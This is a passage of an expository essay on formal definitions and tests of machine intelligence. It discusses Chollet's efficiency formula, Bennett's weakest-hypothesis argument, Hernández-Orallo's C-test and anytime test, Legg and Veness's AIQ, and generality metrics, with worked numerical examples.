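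By comparison, the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model of that size is too small to work by looking up whole conversations. Physical limits therefore rule out Block's machine in practice.

They don't rule out storage in ordinary tests, however, because a fixed exam with 1,000 questions needs a table with only 1,000 rows. Legg and Hutter mention a remedy proposed by David Dowe, which is to require a machine taking the Turing test to have a compressed representation of the subject. A plain table would fail this requirement. Other researchers have put limits of this kind into the definition of intelligence.

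### Wang's insufficient knowledge and resources

In 1995, Pei Wang proposed one of the earliest definitions of intelligence to include learning and limited resources. As Legg and Hutter quote it, intelligence is the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when it doesn't determine what to do, and resources are insufficient when there isn't enough time or memory to consider everything relevant. A doctor in an emergency department usually faces both problems, since the test results are incomplete and the patient can't wait.

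The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, is a program that works under this assumption. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes how it draws conclusions from limited and uncertain evidence and refines its knowledge as new information arrives. After seeing ten black ravens, for example, it could predict that the next one will be black but would have to be able to revise that belief.

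Wang's definition excludes Block's machine, which has a stored reply for everything. It also excludes AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, because AIXI has unlimited computation. Excluding the top agent makes sense if intelligence is a way of coping with limited knowledge and resources, though it sounds strange.

The definition is less useful for comparing systems, because it gives no scale for measuring adaptation and does not specify how scarce the resources must be. A system can also have sufficient knowledge for one part of a task but not another. Some chess programs store perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left, but must still search for a good move in the opening.

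### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a formula for *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He measures efficiency rather than skill alone because, he argues, developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

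The formula separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces. For a game, the learning system might be a procedure for training neural networks, and the skill program would be the finished network that plays. During training, the system receives situations, responds and gets feedback. During evaluation, the finished program runs alone, and its skill is its average score over all possible evaluations.

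The *scope* is the set of tasks the measure averages over. The evaluator gives each task a value, ω, and chooses a threshold, θ, at which a program counts as having solved it. Chollet calls both choices subjective, and for human-like intelligence he would value only tasks relevant to people. Different systems can learn different sets of tasks. If we averaged each system over its own set, one that learned a single task very efficiently could score higher than one that learned a thousand tasks slightly less efficiently. Chollet therefore compares systems only on tasks that all of them can learn to the same threshold.

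The remaining quantities rely on Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and let K(S | x) be the number of bits needed to produce S if we already have x. *Priors*, P, are the fraction of S that the system contains before training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] ÷ K(S)

If S is 1,000 bits long and the untrained system supplies 200 of them, P is 0.2. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to P.

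*Experience*, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives:

E = Σ [K(S | system now) − K(S | system now, new data)] ÷ K(S)

Each term in the sum covers one step of training and measures how much an ideal learner in the system's position could have learned about S from the new data. Noise and lessons the system has already absorbed therefore add nothing. A lesson it failed to absorb counts again when it is repeated, so E can exceed 1. In Chollet's example, a fast learner absorbs enough in the first 10 steps of a course, while a slow learner needs all 100, so the last 90 steps count as experience only for the slow learner.

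*Generalisation difficulty*, GD, measures how far the evaluation goes beyond the training:

GD = K(S | shortest perfect training program, initial system) ÷ K(S)

It is 0 if S can be produced from just the simplest program that was perfect in training and what the system already contained. Chollet uses points on a line to give an example in which these are not enough. Suppose −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1, labeled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet concludes that compressing past experience is not enough to prepare for an uncertain future.

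A *curriculum*, C, is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. The same system may have a good or a bad curriculum, so the formula adds up all those that lead to the threshold, weighted by their probability p(C):

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

If a system reaches the threshold only half the time, it therefore gets about half the credit.

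Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard. The shortest good program is 1,000 bits long, and each system starts with 200 of those bits. Assume ω × θ is 1 and both systems always succeed. The fast learner receives 800 bits of relevant information and absorbs all of it. The slow learner needs repeated lessons and receives 1,800 bits. A third system has the finished program built in.

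| System | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Stored program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three end up playing equally well. If we added up rewards from the first round on, the stored program would have the highest total because it plays well from the start, but Chollet's formula gives it a score of zero.

The formula accounts for storage but not computation. It would not lower the score of a system that spent a billion years searching through programs after each example. Chollet acknowledges this and says others could extend the formula to include computation, time, energy and risk. He leaves them out because he thinks efficient use of information matters most for AI research at present.

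Because the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, no one can calculate it exactly, and its scores depend on the reference machine. If switching machines changed program lengths by 200 bits, the difference would equal all the prior knowledge in the example above.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats skill-acquisition efficiency as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An elderly mathematician may learn new skills slowly and still solve problems that faster learners can't. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim it is the one true definition.

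### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett objects that Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both treat intelligence as a property of software. Whether software succeeds also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism". Descartes thought the pineal gland connected mind and body, and Bennett says AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

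Bennett starts instead from Wang's idea of adaptation with limited resources, and assesses the whole system of body, goals and surroundings. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and others as well. Bennett intends this comparison to cover how many examples a system needs and how much energy it uses. One way to do this is to include the limits in the definition of each task, so that learning a game from ten examples on one battery charge is a different task from learning it with unlimited data and power.

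On this account, an artificial general intelligence is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must decide which questions matter, plan and carry out useful experiments, and learn what causes what. It must also balance exploring against using what it already knows. Limits on computation, memory and energy are central because no scientist can run every experiment.

The scientist is an attractive example because research largely involves problems that nobody has solved, but it makes a human profession the pass mark. The comparison between systems avoids human pass marks and weights, but it will rarely rank one system above another. If a person can peel an orange and a language model can't, while the model can translate a language the person doesn't know, neither counts as more adaptable. Leike and Hutter's finding that every agent is Pareto optimal reflects a similar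 problem.

### Weak constraints and short descriptions

Bennett (2023) also argues, in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, that to learn efficiently, a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting the examples. The *weakness* of a hypothesis is the number of possible statements consistent with it. "All things are blue crabs" is a short hypothesis but a very strong one, because it rules out nearly everything.

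His proof includes a small artificial case with six possible descriptions of the world. The examples cover three of them, two correct and one incorrect. Two hypotheses fit these examples: "the description contains z" and "the description contains j and k". The first is shorter, but it allows none of the three remaining descriptions, while the second allows two of them.

Any combination of those three might also turn out to be correct, which makes eight possibilities. The shorter hypothesis survives only if none of them is correct, so its chance is 1 in 8. The weaker one survives if the correct ones are all among the two it allows, so its chance is 4 in 8. In general:

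Chance of generalising = 2^(unseen cases the hypothesis allows) ÷ 2^(all unseen cases)

Bennett tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication, each with 16 possible inputs. A program received some of the solved problems and formed two hypotheses, the weakest and the shortest. The table gives the share of trials in which each hypothesis reproduced all 16 results.

| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
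|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis always did better than the shortest, with a success rate 1.1 to 5 times as high. The smallest advantage, 11% against 10%, is well within the margin of error, and the largest comes from two very low rates. Bennett's later papers describe this as a "110–500% improvement", which is an overstatement, since 1.1 times the rate is only a 10% improvement. The results with 14 examples are the most convincing, but all the tests used toy problems.

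The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, as does the no-free-lunch theorem, yet Bennett finds that one way of choosing hypotheses is best. The results differ because his formula penalises a hypothesis for ruling out a correct answer in an unseen case, but not for allowing an incorrect one. A classifier has to choose one label, while a weak hypothesis can allow several answers. Bennett notes that with no evidence, the best hypothesis by his measure is to assume nothing.

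In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) defends equal weights by arguing that the environment is impartial between goals. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) states the same result for a "maximally uninformative" prior. However, the tasks that people and animals face are not a random draw from all possible tasks, even if impartiality may be a fair assumption about the universe.

Bennett also explains why short rules so often work. If vocabulary were unlimited, each hypothesis could have its own single term, so all hypotheses would be equally short. Real systems have a limited vocabulary, and a process such as natural selection tends to give the simplest forms to the most versatile constraints, much as everyday language has short names for things people mention often. On this account, simple rules tend to generalise well, but their simplicity is not the cause.

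Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because someone has to list the possible statements before counting how many a hypothesis allows. Measuring weakness therefore requires choosing a vocabulary, just as Legg and Hutter's formula requires choosing a programming language. Bennett would reply that a system's body and hardware determine its vocabulary, which makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't tell us how to compare systems with different bodies.

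### What testers can measure in a large trained model

Some of the resources a model uses are easy to measure. Testers can record its skill at a chosen task, how many examples they gave it and how long it took. Its developer can also measure the computation and energy it used, and knows how much data went into its training. These measurements cover much of what Bennett means by sample and energy efficiency, at least for a task that the model learns during the test.

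The priors and experience in Chollet's definition are much harder to measure, because it is unclear which stage of a large model counts as the initial system. If it is the untrained network, nearly everything the model has learned counts as experience. If it is the trained model, given a new puzzle with three examples, all its earlier training counts as prior knowledge and only the three examples count as experience.

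The choice of initial system affects the score, even though the formula adds priors (P) and experience (E) together, because the formula also measures generalisation difficulty (GD) relative to that system. Suppose we start from the untrained network and P is 0, E is 1 and GD is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.4. If we start from the finished model instead, P might be 0.9 and E 0.1. The initial system now lacks only a tenth of the solution, so neither GD nor the score can exceed 0.1. The score falls by at least three quarters, even though the model and its answers are the same.

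For people, birth is a more natural starting point. Chollet argues that evolution can encode only a limited amount of information in genes, so innate human knowledge is fairly small. He describes this knowledge using Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Psychologists have not settled the exact list, even for people.

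Even if we agreed on a starting point for a model, we would have to work out how much of its training data was relevant to the task and new to the model at the time. Nobody can do this exactly for billions of pages of text. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is "generally impractical". He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and asking which needs less experience to reach the same level of skill. This is feasible for two models that start from the same training data, but not for a person and a large language model, because their priors are too different. Keeping test questions secret helps because a model can't memorize the exact answers, but its training data may still have included very similar problems.

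Testers can't directly measure intelligence as Wang defines it, but they can restrict a model's time and information and see how well it performs. Weakness, the number of statements a hypothesis allows, can be calculated exactly in Bennett's arithmetic experiment, but there is no practical way to calculate it for a large model's internal hypotheses because nobody has a list of all the statements the model could represent.

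### Whether a practical limit belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every agent faces them anyway and the definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might one day discover a vastly more powerful form of computation, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

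They make the same objection to a test by W. D. Smith, which includes only problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. They argue that if a breakthrough allowed agents to solve harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent. They also say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters, but as a separate quantity, measured as intelligence per unit of computation.

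Bennett, by contrast, treats the amount of data a system needs as the sole measure of its performance, because any system with enough data and memory can eventually master a task by recording every outcome. If we ignore how much data a system needed, we can't tell whether it understood the task or memorised it.

Legg and Hutter's measure partly accounts for learning, because it already gives higher scores to agents that are "data efficient", meaning that they learn quickly. But it only captures learning that happens during the test, so it doesn't penalise an agent that starts with the answers stored.

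The rat example is persuasive about computation and brain size, but not about stored answers. If the rat could solve only the problems its trainer had drilled it on, we would not credit it with human-level intelligence, however well it did on them. This suggests that although computation and energy can be measured separately from intelligence, as Legg and Hutter propose, a tester needs to know how much information about the answers a system had in advance.

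If a lookup table covered every situation, it would make no practical difference whether an agent looked up its answers or worked them out. Legg and Hutter have this case in mind, and their position is consistent as a point about an ideal definition. But no real system can store that much, and a real test can cover only a tiny sample of situations. A good score on that sample is evidence of how the system would do in other situations only if it didn't already have the answers to the sample.

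## Tests built from definitions that do not mention humans

If a formula generates a test's items, every subject can get new ones, and nobody can store the answers beforehand. The formula can also supply each item's difficulty. In ordinary tests, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out, difficulty comes from how a particular population performed. Since the late 1990s, a few researchers have built tests that set difficulty without using a population's results. On two of these tests, simple programs did about as well as people.

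### Letter sequences graded by a formula

José Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test between 1998 and 2000. It looks like part of an IQ test, since the subject sees the beginning of a sequence of letters and has to continue it. Two of the items appear in a later paper by Hernández-Orallo (2015), *C-tests revisited*:

| Difficulty | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |

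The first sequence jumps three letters at a time. The second alternates between two sequences, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g). The alphabet wraps around, so z comes before a.

The difficulty comes from Levin's Kt complexity, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = smallest value of [length of p + log₂ (steps p takes)] over all programs p that print x

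A computer can calculate Kt, because it can abandon any program that has already run too long to give the lowest value. Kt also makes sense as a measure of difficulty. One way to find the rule behind a sequence is to run every possible program, giving more time to the shorter ones. If program lengths are in bits, this search takes roughly 2^Kt steps, so each extra unit of Kt doubles the number of steps. The C-test uses a coarser unit. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), its difficulty is basically the number of instructions in the shortest program.

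Any sequence can be continued in many ways, so Hernández-Orallo kept only sequences whose shortest rule explained every letter without exceptions and had no alternative of similar complexity. This makes the right answer less open to dispute. It also makes the test depend less on the reference machine, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that some dependence remains.

The score adds up the results at each difficulty, h:

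Score = Σ h^e × (share of items at difficulty h that the subject gets right)

The tester chooses the exponent e, and this choice can change how subjects rank. Suppose the difficulties run from 7 to 14. One subject solves everything up to 10 and nothing above, while another solves half the items at every level. With e = 0, all levels count equally and both subjects score 4. With e = 1, each level counts in proportion to its difficulty, so the first subject scores 34 and the second 42.

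When Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people, they did worse on items with a higher Kt, a measure of difficulty calculated without any data from people. Their scores also correlated strongly with their results on an IQ test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the procedure as amateur and add that performance on many other difficult tasks correlates with IQ too. In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

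People still influenced the test in two ways. Its designers chose the range from 7 to 14 because items below 7 seemed trivial to them and items above 14 seemed very hard. The test also relies on alphabetical order, which is a human convention. If someone shuffled the alphabet, as in the dispute over language models and analogies, a short program could no longer generate "a, d, g, j" unless the machine had the new order built in.

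### An undergraduate project that beat the C-test

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that took IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project, a quarter of a semester's work. Most IQ questions come in a few formats, so the program had routines for arithmetic progressions, Fibonacci series and similar patterns, and a list of 25,143 words for questions about prefixes and suffixes. It beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It also scored slightly better than people on C-tests, and solved some of the high-complexity items. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote that this was fatal to their research plan.

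A more basic weakness of the C-test is that the testers' grading software would get full marks, although it only tries programs one after another. To grade an item, the software must find the shortest program that prints the sequence, and that program also prints the next letter. This takes a lot of computing. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a 15-instruction program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Under a definition like Wang's, which requires an agent to cope with limited resources, such a search would earn no credit, but the C-test records only the answers.

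The test also covers only one kind of task, predicting sequences. The subject cannot explore, because its guesses never change what comes next. Hernández-Orallo had suggested an interactive version with rewards as early as 2000.

### The anytime test

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe published a design for such a version. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score. The score becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

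Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain why the obvious method, drawing environments at random using Legg and Hutter's weights and averaging the rewards, would work badly. The same few simple environments would keep coming up. If the testers banned repeats, they would more or less work through the environments from the simplest upwards and hardly ever reach the complex ones. Many environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot separate good agents from bad ones. Others might take hours to respond to a single action. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward is also a problem, because an agent that spends its first rounds learning may find little reward left.

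The anytime test therefore uses only *reward-sensitive* environments. From any point the agent can reach, at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of steps. The agent can still make a mistake that it can't undo, but its actions can always affect the rewards it gets from then on. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does. One fix would be to give a higher score for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

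The environments must also be *balanced*, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages 0. In one example, a robot sees three cells. One contains a white ball, one contains a black ball and one is empty. The robot has a button for each cell, and earns 1 for choosing the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time. The black ball is never in the first cell.

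| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always press the first button | 0.5 |
| Always press the second button | −0.25 |
| Always press the third button | −0.25 |
| Press at random | 0 |
| Follow the white ball | 1 |

Balance gives all environments the same zero point, so the testers can average results without comparing them with anyone else's.

The test's measure of complexity is a version of Kt that includes the environment's slowest response time, so very slow environments rarely come up. The agent's speed is harder to deal with. If the score were total reward, a fast agent only slightly better than chance could win by making a huge number of moves. Averaging the rewards prevents this, but then an agent could act at random until it happened to be ahead, and stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore reduce the number of moves that count if the agent stops early. If it makes 100 moves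 in the first quarter of the available time and then stops, only the first 25 count.

The difficulty adapts to the subject. The test starts at a complexity of 1 and allows one microsecond in the first environment. Each new environment gets half as much time again as the one before, and its complexity, ξ, depends on the average reward, r, in the previous one:

new ξ = ξ + ξ × r ÷ 2

In the anytime test, an average reward of 0.8 at complexity 10 raises the complexity of the next environment to 14, and a reward of −0.4 lowers it to 8. No environment appears twice. Because the change is proportional to the reward, an agent can't return to easy environments by deliberately failing by a small margin. Computerised exams for people also adapt to performance, but they base the difficulty of their questions on earlier candidates' results, whereas the anytime test calculates it.

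The final score is the average reward over all the environments used. Successful agents move on to harder environments, where they are likely to earn less, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat the level an agent reaches as extra information that doesn't count towards the score. Two agents could therefore get the same score even if one was working at a much higher level.

The short starting time puts people at a serious disadvantage. The time allowed for each environment starts at a microsecond and exceeds a second only after 35 environments, which take about three seconds in all. A person can't react during those 35 and scores 0 in each. A 20-minute test covers only about 50 environments, so even someone who earned the maximum in all the rest would finish with about 0.3. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters a great deal in a short test. They also offer a version that counts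 moves instead of seconds, and suggest using both. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is slow but intelligent.

Grading familiar tasks by the length of their shortest description is difficult. Noughts and crosses takes about 40 rules to describe in the language used for a general game-playing competition. A shorter description surely exists, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered it a challenge to find the shortest one, even for this simple game.

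### Environments made from random programs

In 2011, Legg and Veness avoided having to calculate the complexity of environments by generating random programs and using each one as an environment. Long programs are less likely to come up than short ones, so the sampling gives simple environments more weight. An environment that many programs produce also comes up more often than the length of its shortest program would suggest.

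The reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight one-character instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, looping, reading and writing. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions from an input tape and writes a reward and an observation on an output tape. For example, a program that only copies one symbol from input to output turns an action into a reward, so the agent should keep choosing the highest-numbered action. The first bit of every program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

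Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, which excluded those that never stop. They also replaced the limit on total reward with rewards between −100 and 100 over a fixed number of rounds, because they couldn't check whether a random program would respect the limit. An agent's average result over the sample is its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

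They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which ignores everything and scored 0.
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation.
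4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), a version by Hutter and Legg that adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues.

This was the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn. The tester's choice of episode length can therefore decide which agent comes first. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score. Letting it learn larger models seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

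The environments were less trivial than critics of Legg and Hutter's weights might expect. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found nothing very interesting in programs with fewer than five symbols, and many of those with about 30 seemed incomprehensible to them. To save computing time, they sampled more from the groups of programs where results varied most and corrected for this in the average. For the one agent they checked, this sampling halved the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer.

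Changing the number of symbols, the order of reward and observation, or the limit on computation made no important difference to the results, but these are small changes to a single machine. Legg and Veness expect that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents good with logical rules. They call their result "one data point", but find it encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible scores.

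The ranking is good evidence that approximating universal intelligence is feasible. It is weaker evidence that AIQ measures intelligence, because the researchers judged the scores against their own expectations. The agents also came from one research tradition, each more elaborate than the last, and the test's creators and their colleagues developed the top two. A better check would include agents whose order nobody could predict, or subjects whose intelligence we know something about from other evidence.

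### People and Q-learning in the same environments

People could not realistically take the AIQ test. At four seconds a move, one episode of 100,000 rounds would last more than four days without sleep, and 10,000 episodes would take over a century. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a test for people that takes about 20 minutes. This test was part of a project based on the anytime test, but it left out the adaptive difficulty and the time limits.

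Each environment was a set of cells connected by randomly generated routes. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around it, with Good leaving positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil leaving negative ones. Each character repeated a fixed random series of moves, such as 201210200, where each digit stands for a route. The subject could see all the cells and everything in them, but didn't know which character was which. It had to work this out from the rewards and then try to collect the positive ones.

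The subjects were 20 people (PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department) and an ordinary Q-learning program. The researchers generated 20 tests and gave each one to a different person and to the program. Each test had seven environments, ranging from three cells and 20 moves to nine cells and 80 moves, for a total of 350 moves. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, with an arrow in a green circle for a positive reward or a red circle for a negative one. The researchers avoided signs such as a skull and crossbones for Evil, which would have given people information the program didn't have.

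| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward between people and the Q-learning program was not statistically significant, but 20 pairs of results are too few to show that they were equally good. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, so a large human advantage in these environments is very unlikely.

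People and Q-learning both did worse when the movements of Good and Evil were more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured this complexity by how much a standard compression program could shorten the movements. Complexity had a stronger effect on Q-learning, which they suggest may be because people remember earlier environments, while Q-learning started afresh in each one.

Q-learning also had an advantage, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, and kept the best. This amounted to 4 billion rounds of practice, compared with 350 moves for a person. But choosing one of 400 combinations conveys less than nine bits, so the program started with hardly any information about the answers.

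Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the results therefore fail to reflect the real difference between it and people. They also saw a link between this failure and the undergraduate program's success on IQ tests. A test may work well for comparing people with each other, or machines with each other, and still be useless for placing both on one scale.

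### What a tie could mean

One explanation, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues favour, is that the environments were a poor sample. Good and Evil repeated their moves whatever the subject did, so the subject could not outwit, persuade or cooperate with them. The weighting made very simple patterns likely, and even the complex environments allowed no rich interaction. Legg and Veness similarly suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. The sessions were also short. Good, Evil and the subject can be arranged in the nine cells in several hundred ways, so 80 moves gave neither kind of subject much chance to learn. But longer sessions wouldn't necessarily favour people, because Q-learning improves with practice and people found some of the more complex patterns very difficult.

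The interface may also have held people back. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt this, and think one could even argue that the test favoured people. But Q-learning can record exact estimates for every arrangement it has met, while a person has to remember arrangements of meaningless symbols. People also rely heavily on knowing what things mean, and the researchers had removed meaning to be fair to the program. Researchers could investigate by giving people a written record of every move and reward so far. If their scores rose sharply, memory was the obstacle, and a better sample of environments would not remove it.

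A third possibility is that the definition itself leaves something out. People are capable largely because they build on what they already know. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent separately in each environment, so it never directly measures whether lessons from one environment help in the next. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues want future tests to give more weight to environments where knowledge accumulates. This could count as a better choice of environments rather than a change to the definition, since the formula's set already includes long environments in which early lessons help later. But those environments have long descriptions, so the formula gives them tiny weights. If this explanation is right, even a perfect measurement of universal intelligence could underrate people.

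We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and all three may be partly true. The first seems best supported, because the environments clearly lacked other agents that respond. All three assume that something went wrong, but we could instead accept the result and say that people have no special talent for tasks of this kind. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether people would score much higher than simple learning algorithms, and this experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would.

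The researchers rejected that conclusion because they already believed that people are much more intelligent than Q-learning. They had good grounds, since people can learn languages, run laboratories and write Q-learning programs. But this means that human performance still helped them decide whether the test was any good, even though the test was designed to do without humans and no human choice fixed its rewards or difficulty.

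The anYnt project's page on the research programme behind this experiment, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists another 2011 paper, on a more realistic way of weighting environments, and a 2012 paper on competition and cooperation between agents. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) wrote that every test of ability in practical use for people or animals either had no mathematical foundation or could not assess every kind of system, and that most had both faults.

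### Grading environments by their solutions

In 2015, Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test and argued that the move to interactive tests had taken a wrong turn. In a letter sequence, the shortest program that produces the letters is both the task and its solution, so its length measures the complexity of both. In an interactive environment the two can differ, and Legg and Hutter's weights follow the complexity of the environment. Hernández-Orallo thinks difficulty should depend on the strategy:

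difficulty of a task = length of the shortest agent that reaches an acceptable score

Legg had seen some merit in a similar rule in his thesis. Hernández-Orallo also shows that an agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot reach an acceptable score on any task with a difficulty above 80, because any task on which it reached that score would have a difficulty of 80 at most. The sum of an agent's success rates across all levels of difficulty is therefore always finite. The weights don't have to shrink as difficulty rises, so the easiest tasks need not dominate the score.

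The result helps less with large systems. GPT-3's parameters alone take up about 2.8 trillion bits, so the limit on what it could pass is far beyond any practical test. Hernández-Orallo suggests stopping at a difficulty of about 200 bits, since searching through all strategies of that length is already very hard. The method also needs weights within each difficulty level, because infinitely many environments can share the same simplest solution. One of his proposals weights them by their Kolmogorov complexity, which makes the weights depend on a reference machine again. This dependence applies only among tasks of equal difficulty, so an easy task can no longer outweigh a hard one just because its description is shorter.

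### The C-test for language models

Letter sequences suit language models well because a model can read and answer them without a special interface. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the C-test for these systems, and its subtitle describes the new version as "LLM-referenced" and aimed at "supraintelligence". The method still relies on Kt and the search through programs on which Kt is based. For example, a sequence whose next letter is b qualifies at a low difficulty if every short program that fits the visible letters also continues with b.

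*Artificiality's First Exam* contrasts this approach with Chollet's ARC puzzles, whose designers make most items by hand and set the difficulty by human performance. The puzzles do not use Chollet's formal theory, and systems have repeatedly reached the top of the scale, forcing complete redesigns. A generated test can, in principle, keep producing harder items without people having to invent or solve them.

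The computation needed to check items limits how difficult they can be. To guarantee that an answer is right, testers must rule out every shorter program that would continue the sequence differently. The original C-test needed more than 2 trillion runs for programs of 15 instructions. If the number grew at the same rate, programs of 20 instructions would need about 25 quadrillion. A scale that doesn't depend on people would be most useful for items beyond human ability, but those items also take the most computation to verify. Testers could reduce the computation by sampling programs, as Legg and Veness did, but they would then know only the length of one program for each item, not the item's true difficulty.

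## Measuring breadth separately from skill

The C-test measures the difficulty of the letter sequences a system can continue, but continuing letter sequences is only one kind of task. A measure of breadth has to cover many kinds of task and report the results for each kind separately. Most tests average the results, and a generalist and a specialist can have the same average.

### Two systems with the same average

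Suppose a test has four domains (mathematics, law, chemistry and music), each with four levels of difficulty. System A solves the two easier levels in every domain. System B solves all four levels in mathematics and law but none in chemistry or music. Each solves 8 of the 16 combinations, so both score 50%. Most people would call A broader and B more skilled at what it can do, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

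The testers then split mathematics into three domains: algebra, geometry and probability. Neither system has changed, but B now solves 16 of 24 combinations and scores 67% because it can do all three. A solves 12 of 24 and stays at 50%.

The testers could restore the tie by giving each branch of mathematics a third of the weight of law. They would then have to defend treating mathematics and law as equally important, which is the problem of weighting environments again. Measuring breadth by counting kinds of task also requires a rule for deciding when two tasks are of different kinds.

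Some researchers doubt that one rule could work for every system. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. "Realists" about intelligence say that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, in different ways. "Pluralists" reply that human observers impose the description "path planning", and that the two species face different problems. If the pluralists are right, there is no common list of tasks on which to compare an ant with a person. Even without this dispute, counting is difficult because two sensible testers could draw up different lists of tasks for the same system.

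Checking how evenly a system scores, rather than averaging its scores, can mislead because the result depends on how questions are grouped into tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks of four questions each. The first agent gets similar scores on all six tasks, while the second fails two completely, so the first looks more general. But regrouping the questions by subject shows that the first agent fails every question in one subject, while the second does well on the easy questions and fails mainly on the difficult ones.

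### How sharply success falls with difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define a fully general agent as one that can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. An assistant that could do all simple tasks but nothing harder would be very general but not very capable.

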